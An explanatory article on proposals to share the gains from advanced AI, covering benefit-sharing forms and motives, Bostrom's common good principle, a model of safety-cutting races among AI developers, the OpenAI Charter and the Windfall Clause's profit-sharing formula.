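# Proposals to share the gains from advanced AI, from the common good principle to the 2023 plans for international institutions

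## What it means to share the gains from advanced AI

An advanced AI system is highly capable and general-purpose, so the same system can write software, summarise a contract and help with scientific research. Benefit sharing is any deliberate transfer of the gains from such systems to people or countries that would not otherwise receive them. The gains include profits, tax revenue, use of the systems, the means to build them and, on some accounts, a say in how they develop. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) distinguish resources that someone sets out to distribute from those that spread passively through markets. Selling chatbot subscriptions in Ethiopia at the usual price is therefore ordinary trade, but it becomes benefit sharing if the company or a government pays part of the price so that more Ethiopians can subscribe.

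The question of whether to share the gains from a new technology is older than AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, describe the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. In 1959, by contrast, Volvo let every competitor use its new three-point seat belt without paying royalties.

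Advanced AI could concentrate income and power in a few firms and countries. Very few companies control the production of the hardware it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML builds, and that Nvidia holds over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. If AI replaces labour on a large scale, income would also shift from workers to owners, and poorer countries would lose the advantage that cheap labour now gives them. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, treats this as a serious possibility rather than a forecast, and some of the economists it cites expect AI to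 have only a modest effect on growth.

Markets might spread many of the gains from AI without intervention. Dennis and colleagues take this objection to sharing proposals seriously, noting that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's free language models and that the price of using the leading paid models was falling quickly. But they also calculate that a month of moderate use of one leading paid model cost about $18, which was 9 per cent of monthly output per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Those prices date from around the start of 2025 and will not last. Lack of internet access is harder to fix, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh put the number of people without it at two billion.

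### Two traditions

The windfall tradition deals with wealth that does not yet exist. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, warned that the creators of superintelligence, meaning machines whose general intellectual abilities far exceed those of humans, might build it to serve a select group instead of humanity. O'Keefe and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed a contract to address a related concern. An AI firm would promise in advance to donate a significant part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could have produced them. The clause measures these profits against gross world product, the total yearly economic output of all countries, and a formula called the windfall function sets what the firm owes at each level.

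The digital-development tradition, based in the United Nations and aid agencies, starts from what people lack now and treats unequal access to digital technology as a barrier to development. Its roots are much older than the internet. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) includes a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that Latin American delegates championed the provision because they thought economic growth required access to science. Work in this tradition typically cites connection rates as evidence. Dennis and colleagues report that 37 per cent of people in Sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. They also cite a study of the region that found 47 per cent of city dwellers were connected, compared with 12 per cent of rural residents, and a promise of future profits does little today for the rural majority who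 are offline.

The main dates run as follows.

- 2003: Bostrom publishes his paper on the ethics of superintelligence.
- 2018: OpenAI, later the maker of ChatGPT, adopts a charter whose first principle is "broadly distributed benefits".
- December 2019: O'Keefe and colleagues propose the Windfall Clause.
- March 2023: *Democratising AI* (2023) separates several meanings of its title phrase, among them the wide distribution of AI profits.
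- July 2023: Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe a Frontier AI Collaborative, a public-private partnership that would give countries access to advanced systems.
- October 2023: China announces a Global AI Governance Initiative with "shared benefits" among its principles. In the same month *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a treaty body that would distribute the benefits of its AI research among member states.
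- December 2023: the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI issues its interim report.
- September 2024: the advisory body issues its final report.

### Five things that can be shared

Proposals in both traditions use the word "benefits" for very different goods, mostly money, access to models, compute, capacity and decision rights.

Money comes from AI companies, as a share of profits, or from governments that tax those profits. It can go to individuals as cash transfers, to a government's budget or to an international fund. Recipients can spend it on anything, including things unrelated to AI, which is its great advantage. Givers cannot easily take back a payment, but they can stop future ones. Recipients have reason to expect this, since only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income in 2023, as Dennis and colleagues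 point out. Money can also fail to reach the people it is meant for. Paying through a government raises questions of transparency, while bypassing the government lets outsiders decide how a country divides its resources.

Researchers disagree about whether money is better than help in kind. Sastry and colleagues note that many economists see good theoretical reasons to prefer cash. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh lean towards help in kind. They argue that development aid arrives with conditions and distortions and that institutional reform may take decades, whereas telephones helped people in low-income countries to earn a living, learn and cope with emergencies without the same overheads. The phone example supports their view less than it seems to, because most people bought their phones. It shows that a technology is valuable once people have it, which is compatible with giving them the money to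 buy it.

Access to models means the use of finished AI systems. The company that owns the model usually provides it, sometimes with public help. The US export credit agency, for example, authorised nearly $8 million of financing between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI, a very small sum for the purpose. Recipients range from a student with a phone to a firm that builds a crop-advice service on top of the model. The form of access determines what recipients can do and whether the company can withdraw it. When people use the model through an ordinary application or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model, the system stays on the company's computers and the company can cut off a user at any time. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters of the trained model, anyone can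 download and modify them, and no one can recall the copies.

Each channel has its own danger. A country that runs public services on a revocable API may become dependent on a foreign supplier, who can then make demands. Publishing the weights removes the supplier's power to do this but raises a security problem, because advanced AI is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both good and harm. A model that helps a laboratory design drugs may help someone else design a toxin. How much sharing must add to proliferation, the spread of such dangerous capabilities to more actors, is one of the most contested questions in the field.

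Compute is the computing power that AI runs on, whether as chips or rented time in a data centre. Governments, cloud companies, philanthropists or a group of states with a common pool could supply it. The direct recipients would be developers and universities, and everyone else would benefit later, if at all. Recipients can use compute to train a model, adapt an existing one to a local language, or run an application. Sastry and colleagues rate how easily an owner can exclude others from each ingredient of AI: high for compute, medium for data, talent and trained models, and low for algorithms. Compute is also rivalrous, meaning that one user's time on a chip is unavailable to others, so the giver gives up its own use of whatever it shares.

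A supplier can cut off rented computing time, while chips in the recipient's own building stay there. But those chips need electricity, water for cooling and skilled staff, so Sastry and colleagues think that setting chips aside for delivery to poorer countries would usually be a poor choice for now. They suggest reserving part of the world's existing data-centre capacity for those countries at subsidised prices. The advice is sensible on cost and speed, but following it would give recipients the form of compute that a supplier can most easily switch off. Sharing compute also creates a security risk, because the wrong people could train a dangerous model if they had enough of it.

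A society can use the other goods only if it has absorptive capacity, meaning the skills, infrastructure and institutions needed to put a technology to use. Ho and colleagues name education, infrastructure and a local commercial ecosystem as its components, and doubt that an access programme would do much for development without large spending on all three. Aid agencies, universities, international bodies and AI companies can build capacity for students, civil servants, firms and whole unconnected regions. Donors abroad cannot take back an education or a fibre-optic cable already laid, though they can stop funding future classes. The security risk is low, and Dennis and colleagues place digital infrastructure among the few measures that rich states could start at once. Emigration threatens capacity; by one count that Dennis and colleagues cite, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in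 India were still there in 2022.

Decision rights are votes, vetoes and seats in the bodies that decide which AI systems companies and states build, under what rules, and who gains from them. States and company boards hold these rights now and would have to give some up to governments without an AI industry of their own or to representatives of the public. The UN advisory body examined a sample of seven international AI governance initiatives from outside the UN and found that the seven rich democracies of the G7 took part in all of them, while 118 countries took part in none. Those who give up rights risk delay or deadlock. The chief risk to recipients is that, even if a treaty makes their seats hard to revoke, the states and firms that own the technology can make the important decisions elsewhere.

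A seat on a governing body is less obviously a "gain" than money is. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend a universal claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They treat the claim that people have a right to a say in how others govern it as separate, though probably also true. The distinction is useful because a country might receive generous payments without any influence over their size, or sit on a board that never distributes anything.

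### The typology and motives of Dennis and colleagues

Dennis and colleagues classify the benefits differently. They follow the chain by which AI creates value and identify three things to share: development resources, access to finished systems, and financial proceeds. Their report adds "Sharing Governance" as another form near the end. *Ways Forward for Global AI Benefit Sharing* uses the same three categories. Access and money correspond directly to items in the five-part list, but "resources" combines compute, technical talent, data and information about training methods. The five-part list separates compute from capacity because a supplier can end a cloud contract overnight but cannot remove what an engineer has learned. This separation makes data and training methods hard to place, because they are inputs, like compute, but anyone can copy them once they are public, like model weights.

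They also group the motives for sharing into three kinds. The economic motive is to speed up growth in low- and middle-income countries and to compensate people whose work AI takes over. The second motive is to support technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and without undue outside control. The third is geopolitical: a leading AI state may share to win allies, open markets for its companies or persuade other countries to accept safety rules.

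Different motives call for sharing different goods. Cash suits the economic motive but does little for self-determination if the recipient spends it all on foreign subscriptions. Revocable access suits a state that wants a bargaining tool, but because it can be withdrawn, it troubles a recipient that wants independence. Dennis and colleagues remark that an effect one side sees as coercion may look like success to the other.

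All three motives concern the effects of sharing, while other arguments concern what people are owed. *Democratising AI* presents the distribution of profits partly as compensation for the human labour and creativity in training data, which took centuries to accumulate. Sastry and colleagues report the same argument, and add that everyone in the world bears some of the risk from AI development and so might deserve some of the benefit. The difference matters because a state that shares for strategic reasons may stop when its strategy changes, whereas an obligation to share would remain.

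### An invented example

Suppose a country of 20 million people receives an offer worth $100 million, spread equally over four years, and can choose one of five forms for it. The supplier withdraws after two years, when $50 million has been spent. The country, the offer and the prices for chips, training and the seat are invented. The price of model use is the $18 a month that Dennis and colleagues calculated, and the electricity figure is based on the 10.2 kilowatts that Sastry and colleagues give for a system of eight chips.

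| Form of the offer | What two years of it provide | What remains after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $50 million, or $2.50 per person | Savings and anything durable that the money bought |
| Model credits at $18 per user per month | Regular use for about 116,000 people | Finished documents and code, and users' experience; services that call the model stop |
| Chips at $40,000 each, installed | 1,250 chips, drawing about 1.6 megawatts before cooling | The chips, for as long as the country can power and repair them |
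| Training at $25,000 per person | 2,000 trained people | Their skills, though only 400 people at home if four in five emigrate |
| One of ten seats on the board of a shared data centre | A vote on who uses the machines | A vote over whatever the shared body itself owns, which may be nothing |

The credits reach the most people directly but leave the country with the least afterwards. They could leave it worse off than if it had refused them, if its clinics had moved their records onto a service that then became unavailable. But the outcome depends on the terms as much as on what is provided. If the supplier had handed over a model's weights instead of credits, the country would keep a working model, though a slowly ageing one, as long as it had computers to run it. If the supplier had rented out chips in its own data centre, the third row would read like the second. Cash would last if it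 were put in an endowment, but not if it were spent on two years of salaries.

Credits give the supplier more control than chips do. If a country's police began using the technology to track journalists, the supplier could stop that use the same day by ending the credits, whereas chips already in the country would keep working. Engineers might one day build controls into chips that let a supplier limit their use remotely, an idea that Dennis and colleagues consider promising but in need of much more research. Such controls would make chips safer to give away, but also much more like credits, and a country that had chosen chips for independence would have to ask who could restrict their use.

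## The common good principle, 2003 to 2019

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence might have no rival and could bring about almost any outcome, so the goal its designers chose would determine who benefited. He argued that at least all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share. He gave no formula for dividing the benefits. If they were vast enough, he reasoned, even a tiny share would guarantee a person a very long and very good life, so the exact split mattered less than making sure everyone got something.

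That reasoning works only for enormous gains. If AI added 5 per cent to the world's output, a tiny share of the increase would barely help anyone, and people would have good reason to argue about the split. The 2003 argument also leaves the decision with whoever programs the machine. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom looked for a commitment that researchers, firms and states could make long before the machine existed.

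### A promise made early

Chapter 14 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* sets out the common good principle, which places two conditions on developing superintelligence: its sole purpose must be to benefit everyone, and it must serve "widely shared ethical ideals". Bostrom meant this as a moral norm that individuals and organisations could adopt voluntarily and that states might later write into law and treaty. He conceded that the wording was vague and would eventually have to be turned into specific requirements that outsiders could verify.

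The case for adopting the principle early is that a firm that does not know who will build superintelligence gives up very little by promising to share profits it will probably never earn. Bostrom illustrated this with a "windfall clause", which O'Keefe and colleagues later worked out as a contract. A firm's shareholders would keep all profits up to some very high threshold, say a trillion dollars a year, and everything above it would go to all of humanity, either in equal shares or by some other universal moral criterion. He called this "substantially costless" because any given firm was extremely unlikely to cross the threshold, and managers and investors ordinarily ignore such remote possibilities. A state could similarly promise that if its economy ever exceeded, say, 90 per cent of world output, it would distribute the excess evenly to everyone.

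The payment per person would depend heavily on the size of the windfall. A firm with annual profits of $1.5 trillion would owe $500 billion, or about $62 for each of eight billion people. With profits of $20 trillion, it would owe nearly $2,400 per person, which is still far from the very good life that Bostrom had in mind in 2003.

Bostrom also expected collaboration to make AI safer. *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's guide to this part of the book, summarises his argument. If several projects are close to success and the first will get most of the benefits, each has a reason to neglect safety to win. Projects that collaborate can slow down, share ideas about safety and avoid the damage of open conflict. The guide adds that agreement is easiest while nobody knows who will benefit most, but at that stage few people think the technology important enough to negotiate over.

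### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the worry about racing mathematically. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds. Capability largely decides the race when μ is large, but a reckless team can easily overtake a more capable one when μ is small.

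The remaining variable is enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing to another. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so a team does not care who wins when e = 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, because the AI succeeds with probability s and the team values its own success more highly than a rival's by e. The expected gain from the cut is therefore εse/μ. The expected loss is ε/n, from the added risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway. When the gain and loss are equal, no team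 can do better by changing only its own choice, so the teams are in a Nash equilibrium. Solving for s gives s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

With five teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 1/5 and the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 2/5 and the risk falls to 60 per cent. At an enmity of 0.2, the teams take full precautions and the risk falls to zero. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 is low enough for both to take full precautions.

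Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For five teams and μ = 1, their formulas give the following risks of disaster.

| Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 54% | 39% |

More information makes the race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks to catch up, and a leader that learns a rival is close has a reason to cut safety to stay ahead.

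Sharing the gains would lower e. Suppose three teams compete, and success is worth 100 units to the winner and nothing to its two rivals, so e = 1. If a binding agreement leaves the winner with 50 units and gives each rival 25, a rival's success is worth half as much to a team as its own, and e falls to 0.5. Each team then gains less from overtaking a rival, relative to what it would lose in a disaster, so it has less reason to cut safety.

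Armstrong and colleagues did not model profit-sharing, but they suggested reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. A promise to share profits with all of humanity would probably reduce enmity less than a deal among the rivals, because members of the losing teams would get only the same small payment as everyone else. It would lower enmity substantially if the teams cared about humanity as a whole or feared that a winner would leave them with nothing, but it would have little effect on a team that was racing for military power or prestige.

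The model makes the strong assumptions that the first AI decides everything, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that every precaution slows a team down. It also assumes that all teams feel the same enmity towards one another, but not enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Arizona State University, questioned the simpler race model in Bostrom's chapter, in comments that appear in *Superintelligence 28*. He doubted that safety and capability trade off as directly as the model assumes. Firms might invest in safety because their researchers care about it or their customers reward it, and a system that works closely with people may need to be safe to be useful. He thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality well and was most useful for exposing assumptions and prompting richer models. He also pointed out that many of Bostrom's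 proposals assume rapid progress. A highly secretive international project, for instance, makes less sense if building advanced AI is slow and incremental.

A member of the reading group replied that policy should concentrate on cases where incentives do not favour safety, since those are the ones it can improve. That is a good reason to prepare for a race, but it does not show that the model describes a race accurately. If Brundage is right about incentives, sharing the gains will improve safety less than the table indicates, and the argument for sharing them will have to depend more on fairness.

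### Three criteria for dividing the gains

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018), which earlier circulated as *Policy Desiderata*, addresses fairness. It identifies how superintelligence would differ from ordinary policy problems and works out how those differences should shift people's views, whatever their starting point, rather than defending one theory of justice. It proposes three criteria for allocating wealth and power.

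Under universal benefit, everyone alive during the transition to superintelligence gets some share of the gains. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. They argue that if superintelligence could destroy humanity, its developers are putting her at risk too, so fairness requires that she also benefit if things go well. They extend this into a general principle of compensating people for the risks that others impose on them, especially when the harm would kill them and nobody could compensate them afterward. They add that policymakers should not apply the principle so strictly that it discourages useful experiments. The argument gives a reason to owe the girl something, but it does not make the risk acceptable to her, because nobody asked for her consent and a promise of future benefits is worth nothing if superintelligence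 destroys humanity.

Epsilon-magnanimity takes its name from the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. It requires a very rich future society to fulfil the many goals that would cost only a minute fraction of its resources and that few people would oppose except on grounds of cost. A basic income is one example. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5 per cent of world output could give every person $40,000 a year if the economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, which would take about six doublings. A poor state would achieve little by giving away 0.1 per cent of its output, but the same share from an extremely rich state could decide whether billions of people live well. The priority is therefore to ensure that the share given away is not zero.

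This is a more exact version of Bostrom's 2003 argument, and it requires less than the common good principle does. A state could meet this weaker requirement while keeping 99.9 per cent of an immense fortune, but it would hardly have developed superintelligence only for the benefit of all.

By continuity, Bostrom and colleagues mean limiting two kinds of upheaval. One is concentration, in which wealth and power become more unequal. The other is permutation, in which people's future positions no longer correspond to their present ones. They also want institutions to stay stable enough for agreements and social safety nets to survive.

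The criterion draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the rules of society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. Extra money matters less to people the more they have, so they would gain from insuring one another if they did not know who would win. Bostrom and colleagues think the same is true of power. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own lives than take a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none.

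Continuity is the hardest of the criteria to defend to someone with nothing. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that if everyone swapped places at random, the poor could expect to gain at the expense of elites. They reply that people who favour redistribution usually want to reduce inequality, which a swap would not do.

### From Asilomar to the OpenAI Charter

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published 23 principles after a conference at Asilomar in California. Three of them deal with sharing. Under Shared Benefit, AI technologies should "benefit and empower as many people as possible". Under Shared Prosperity, society should share the wealth that AI creates broadly, for the benefit of all humanity. The Common Good principle, the only one of the three limited to superintelligence, keeps both halves of Bostrom's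 sentence and adds that the benefit must go to humanity rather than to a single state or organisation.

*AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018) collected reactions to the Shared Benefit principle. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene saw value in accepting the principle before anyone had advanced AI, because people would then be telling the eventual owner, "It's not yours." John Havens, who directed an initiative on AI ethics at the engineering association IEEE, wanted the principle to state that it applied regardless of a country's wealth, since otherwise it might mean only that people should get the benefits they could afford. The philosopher Patrick Lin worried that an instruction to benefit as many people as possible could justify severe harm to a few. His objection is strongest against the Shared Benefit wording, because a principle that requires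 benefit for all humanity does not permit leaving a small group out.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to using any influence it obtained over artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also promised to avoid uses that would unduly concentrate power, and declared that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. The Charter is narrower than Bostrom's principle, which sets a condition on anyone's development of superintelligence. It binds only OpenAI, and only in how the company uses whatever influence it gains. The Charter omits Bostrom's reference to widely shared ethical ideals, and does not specify a sum or recipients. OpenAI's cap on its investors' profits was a separate measure.

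To discourage racing, the Charter promised that if a project that shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. This would reduce two of the risk factors in *Racing to the Precipice*, the number of teams and the enmity between them, just as the danger was growing. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified, and if it had nearly won the race itself, it would have a strong incentive to find fault with the others.

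### When the leaders become known

A member of the reading group behind *Superintelligence 28* objected to Bostrom's argument on the grounds that everyone would support the common good principle before superintelligence existed, but a party that gained an advantage would be unlikely to share it, least of all with competitors or enemies. Expected costs support this objection. Suppose a promise would oblige the winner to give away $1 trillion. A firm with one chance in a thousand of winning faces an expected cost of $1 billion, while a firm with one chance in three faces about $333 billion. The leading firm therefore has a strong reason to refuse or withdraw, and the firms behind it have a new reason to insist on the promise. An early promise helps only if the leader cannot abandon it later.

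Even if a promise to share the gains survives, it will do less for safety once leaders emerge, because teams will know more about one another by then. In the race model with five teams, lowering enmity to 0.2 removes the risk of disaster when the teams know nothing about one another, but leaves it at 39 per cent when they know everything.

Ignorance about who would develop advanced AI was also never complete. Bostrom and colleagues admit that some places were always less likely than others to produce it, and the girl in Azerbaijan could be almost certain that her village would not. A laboratory with a real chance of winning has a selfish reason to agree to share with its rivals, because the agreement insures it against losing. It has no such reason to include the village, which has no possible winnings to offer in return. The veil of ignorance can therefore support a bargain among contenders,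 but sharing with everyone needs a moral argument.

The phrase "widely shared ethical ideals" also doesn't specify how many people must share an ideal. Almost everyone agrees that children should not starve, and epsilon-magnanimity covers many goals of that kind, but people disagree deeply about religion, free speech and the authority of the state. If a majority is enough, the principle lets majorities override minorities, and if unanimity is required, very few ideals will qualify.

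Brundage (2015) reviewed the book in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. He called the principle a worthy one to instil in AI researchers but doubted how much progress it represented. He noted that people had long called for building values into the design and governance of technology, and that AI already affected billions of lives, so governing it more democratically might be important whether or not superintelligence ever arrived. The criticism is fair to the part of the principle about ideals but less fair to the part about benefits, because Bostrom, in his windfall sketch, at least named a threshold and said what should happen to the money above it.

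### A defence that does not depend on ignorance

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make the moral argument that universal sharing needs. They defend what they call the Central Claim, that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from the invention and use of advanced technologies. It applies to technologies that could both transform many areas of life and create enormous value. A merely theoretical opportunity to benefit does not satisfy the claim. Their five arguments for it remain valid after the winner is known.

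The first argument for sharing the gains is based on human rights. People have rights to essentials such as food, health and education, so they have a claim to technology that is necessary to secure these rights or is the best feasible way to do so. States have the primary duty to meet this claim, but when they fail, the duty can pass to anyone able to help, including technology companies. The argument is strong where people are in severe need, but it no longer applies once everyone's basic rights are met.

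An argument from beneficence has no such limit. It rests on the principle that people ought to do something extraordinarily good if they can do it at little cost to themselves. Developers may answer that building advanced AI costs them a great deal. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that this cost is small relative to the possible global gains, though they accept that some philosophers think the absolute cost also matters.

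The next argument is about luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before age five as one born in a high-income country, and no child chooses where to be born. Many people agree that this is unfair, but fewer agree that unfairness alone obliges someone who did not cause it to correct it, which is the weakest point in the argument.

Their fourth argument is that AI developers draw on knowledge that people have accumulated over millennia, and on schools, public research and infrastructure that others maintain today. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick denied that people must pay for public goods from which they merely happen to benefit. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh respond that AI companies actively use public knowledge, on an industrial scale, to create commercial value. It is harder to show that everyone on Earth has contributed, including young children and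 the inhabitants of remote islands. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody could trace each person's contribution, so the best way to repay contributors is to benefit everyone.

The last argument is based on the rules of the world economy, which shape people's lives without their consent and often favour rich countries. On this view, those who profit from unjust rules, or can offset their effects, have a duty to help the people they disadvantage. Unlike the argument from luck, this one depends on contested claims about what causes poverty.

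Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on the overlap between these arguments and do not claim that any one is decisive. A reader who rejects one may still accept the conclusion because of another. *Policy Desiderata* bases universal benefit on compensation for imposed risk, which Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention only as a further argument that supporters could develop. They accept that inventors may deserve a larger return than other people, both for fairness and to keep innovation going, but they reject a right to exclusive benefit. Bostrom's windfall sketch is compatible with this view, since it leaves shareholders an enormous sum before anyone else is paid.

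The moral defence loses the appeal to self-interest. In 2014 Bostrom could tell a firm that a promise would cost it almost nothing, whereas Gabriel and Kasirzadeh have to tell a successful firm that it owes the world part of what it has. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, which such a duty would cover. He and Kasirzadeh conclude that in almost all circumstances resembling today's "something significant is owed to all", but they leave open how much, and whether it should arrive as money, services or cheap access through the market.

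## The Windfall Clause and how it would work

Endorsing the common good principle does not oblige a firm to pay anyone. In 2018 the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, asked a summer intern, Cullen O'Keefe, whether a company could lawfully commit itself to paying by contract. Researchers there had liked Bostrom's sketch of a windfall clause for some time. In Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), a podcast interview, O'Keefe recalled that they had not pursued it because directors must manage a company in its own and its shareholders' interests, and nobody was sure that this duty allowed such a promise.

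O'Keefe's research led to *The Windfall Clause*, which he and five co-authors published first as a conference paper and then, in 2020, as a full report. By then he worked at OpenAI, which had helped fund the report. The authors disclose both facts and admit they are not very confident that firms should adopt the clause.

The contract is between a signatory and a distributor. The signatory is a firm that builds or uses, or tries to build or use, AI capable of earning windfall profits. A state or a university could also sign, but O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on private companies, which lead the field and owe duties to shareholders. The distributor is an organisation that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. "Profits" means income before income tax, ideally for the whole corporate group. Profits become a windfall at roughly 1 per cent of gross world product in a single year.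 In 2018 that would have been about $858 billion, nearly eight times what the world's most profitable company, Saudi Aramco, earned. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached this threshold.

### Why a firm might agree

Because the clause is voluntary, the people who run a firm need a reason to sign. One benefit is goodwill among customers, which is how companies usually justify their charitable giving. The effect on staff may matter more. Employees at Google and Microsoft had recently protested against military and immigration contracts, and machine-learning researchers were scarce enough for their employers to listen. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 per cent lower wages than firms with a poor one. The study compares different firms, so it cannot show how much any one firm would save by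 signing. In the Future of Life Institute interview, O'Keefe guessed that the outcome would depend largely on whether managers liked the idea and employees pushed for it.

The clause could also lower political risk, the danger that governments or activists will act against the firm. A government has less reason to seize a foreign company that has promised to share its profits with that government's citizens. The report's historical example is Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, which mined uranium in the Belgian Congo for the first atomic bombs. The company grew so rich that it feared criticism and nationalisation, and in 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to how much the company had made.

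All these benefits would begin when the firm signed, while any payments might be decades away. Even if the benefits and payments were equal in size, a firm would prefer to get the benefits first.

Signing could also make a firm look ridiculous or dangerous. O'Keefe compared it to Boeing announcing that if it ever built a Death Star, it would use it only for good. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that signing is, if anything, evidence that managers do not expect a windfall, since directors who expected one could hardly justify the cost to shareholders. This reply addresses the embarrassment but weakens the argument that signing earns goodwill, because a well-informed public would give a firm little credit for a promise it never expects to pay for.

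### The windfall function

O'Keefe and colleagues set six criteria for a good windfall function.

- **Transparency:** outsiders can easily work out what a signatory owes and whether it has paid.
- **Scale-sensitivity:** the sum depends on the size of the world economy, so that ordinary profits do not turn into a "windfall" merely because everything has grown.
- **Adequacy:** payments are large enough to ease the problems that motivate the clause, such as mass unemployment.
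- **Pre-windfall commitment:** a signatory pays small sums before its profits reach the windfall level. This gives the distributor some practice and makes it harder for the firm to claim later that it never meant to commit itself.
- **Incentive alignment:** a signatory that earns more always keeps more.
- **Competitiveness:** a signatory can still hold its own against firms that have not signed.

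The Windfall Clause's illustrative function works like a progressive income tax, with a separate rate for each slice of profit. The paper calls it a proof of concept and says a final version will probably look different. The middle column below converts the brackets into dollars for a world economy of $268 trillion, the size used in one of the paper's examples.

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Profits in a $268 trillion economy | Rate on profits within the bracket |
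|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $268 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $268 billion to $2.68 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $2.68 trillion to $26.8 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $26.8 trillion | 50% |

The 1 per cent rate roughly matches what a typical large American company gives to charity, and the 20 per cent rate is just below the US federal corporate tax rate of 21 per cent. In 2018, Apple made about $60 billion in profit and would have owed nothing. Saudi Aramco's profits were 0.13 per cent of gross world product, so it would have owed 1 per cent of the amount above the first threshold, or roughly $250 million.

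A firm whose profits equal 2 per cent of gross world product would pay nothing on the first 0.1 per cent. It would pay a rate of 1 per cent on the next 0.9 per cent, which comes to 0.009 per cent of gross world product, and a rate of 20 per cent on the last 1 per cent, which comes to 0.2 per cent. The total is 0.209 per cent of gross world product, about a tenth of the firm's profits.

In the report's other example, a firm makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the OECD expects gross world product to be $268 trillion in 2010 prices. The firm owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20 per cent of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion), for a total of $488.12 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues chose the profit figure only for illustration, and the year because it was close to the median date at which surveyed AI researchers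 expected machines to outperform people at every task.

Whether the function raises enough money depends heavily on who receives it. The total is more than Americans gave to charity in 2018, but an equal split among everyone alive would give each person only about $61 a year. That would be little help as the "unemployability insurance" that the authors hope the clause might provide for people whose work has disappeared. The money would do far more if it went only to the poorest.

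Tying the brackets to the world economy also has a drawback. The OECD forecast does not account for advanced AI. If AI doubled the world economy to $536 trillion while the firm's profits stayed at $5 trillion, those profits would fall below 1 per cent of the world economy and the firm would owe about $45 billion, less than a tenth of what it would owe under the forecast. The rule is meant to work this way, since the firm's share of the economy would have halved, but just as many people would have lost their jobs.

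The brackets also apply to each firm separately. A single firm with profits equal to 4.5 per cent of gross world product would owe 0.709 per cent of gross world product. Five firms with profits of 0.9 per cent each would earn the same amount but owe only 0.04 per cent in total. O'Keefe accepted in the Future of Life Institute interview that the technology industry might earn a windfall while no single firm did, and that the clause as drafted would then do little.

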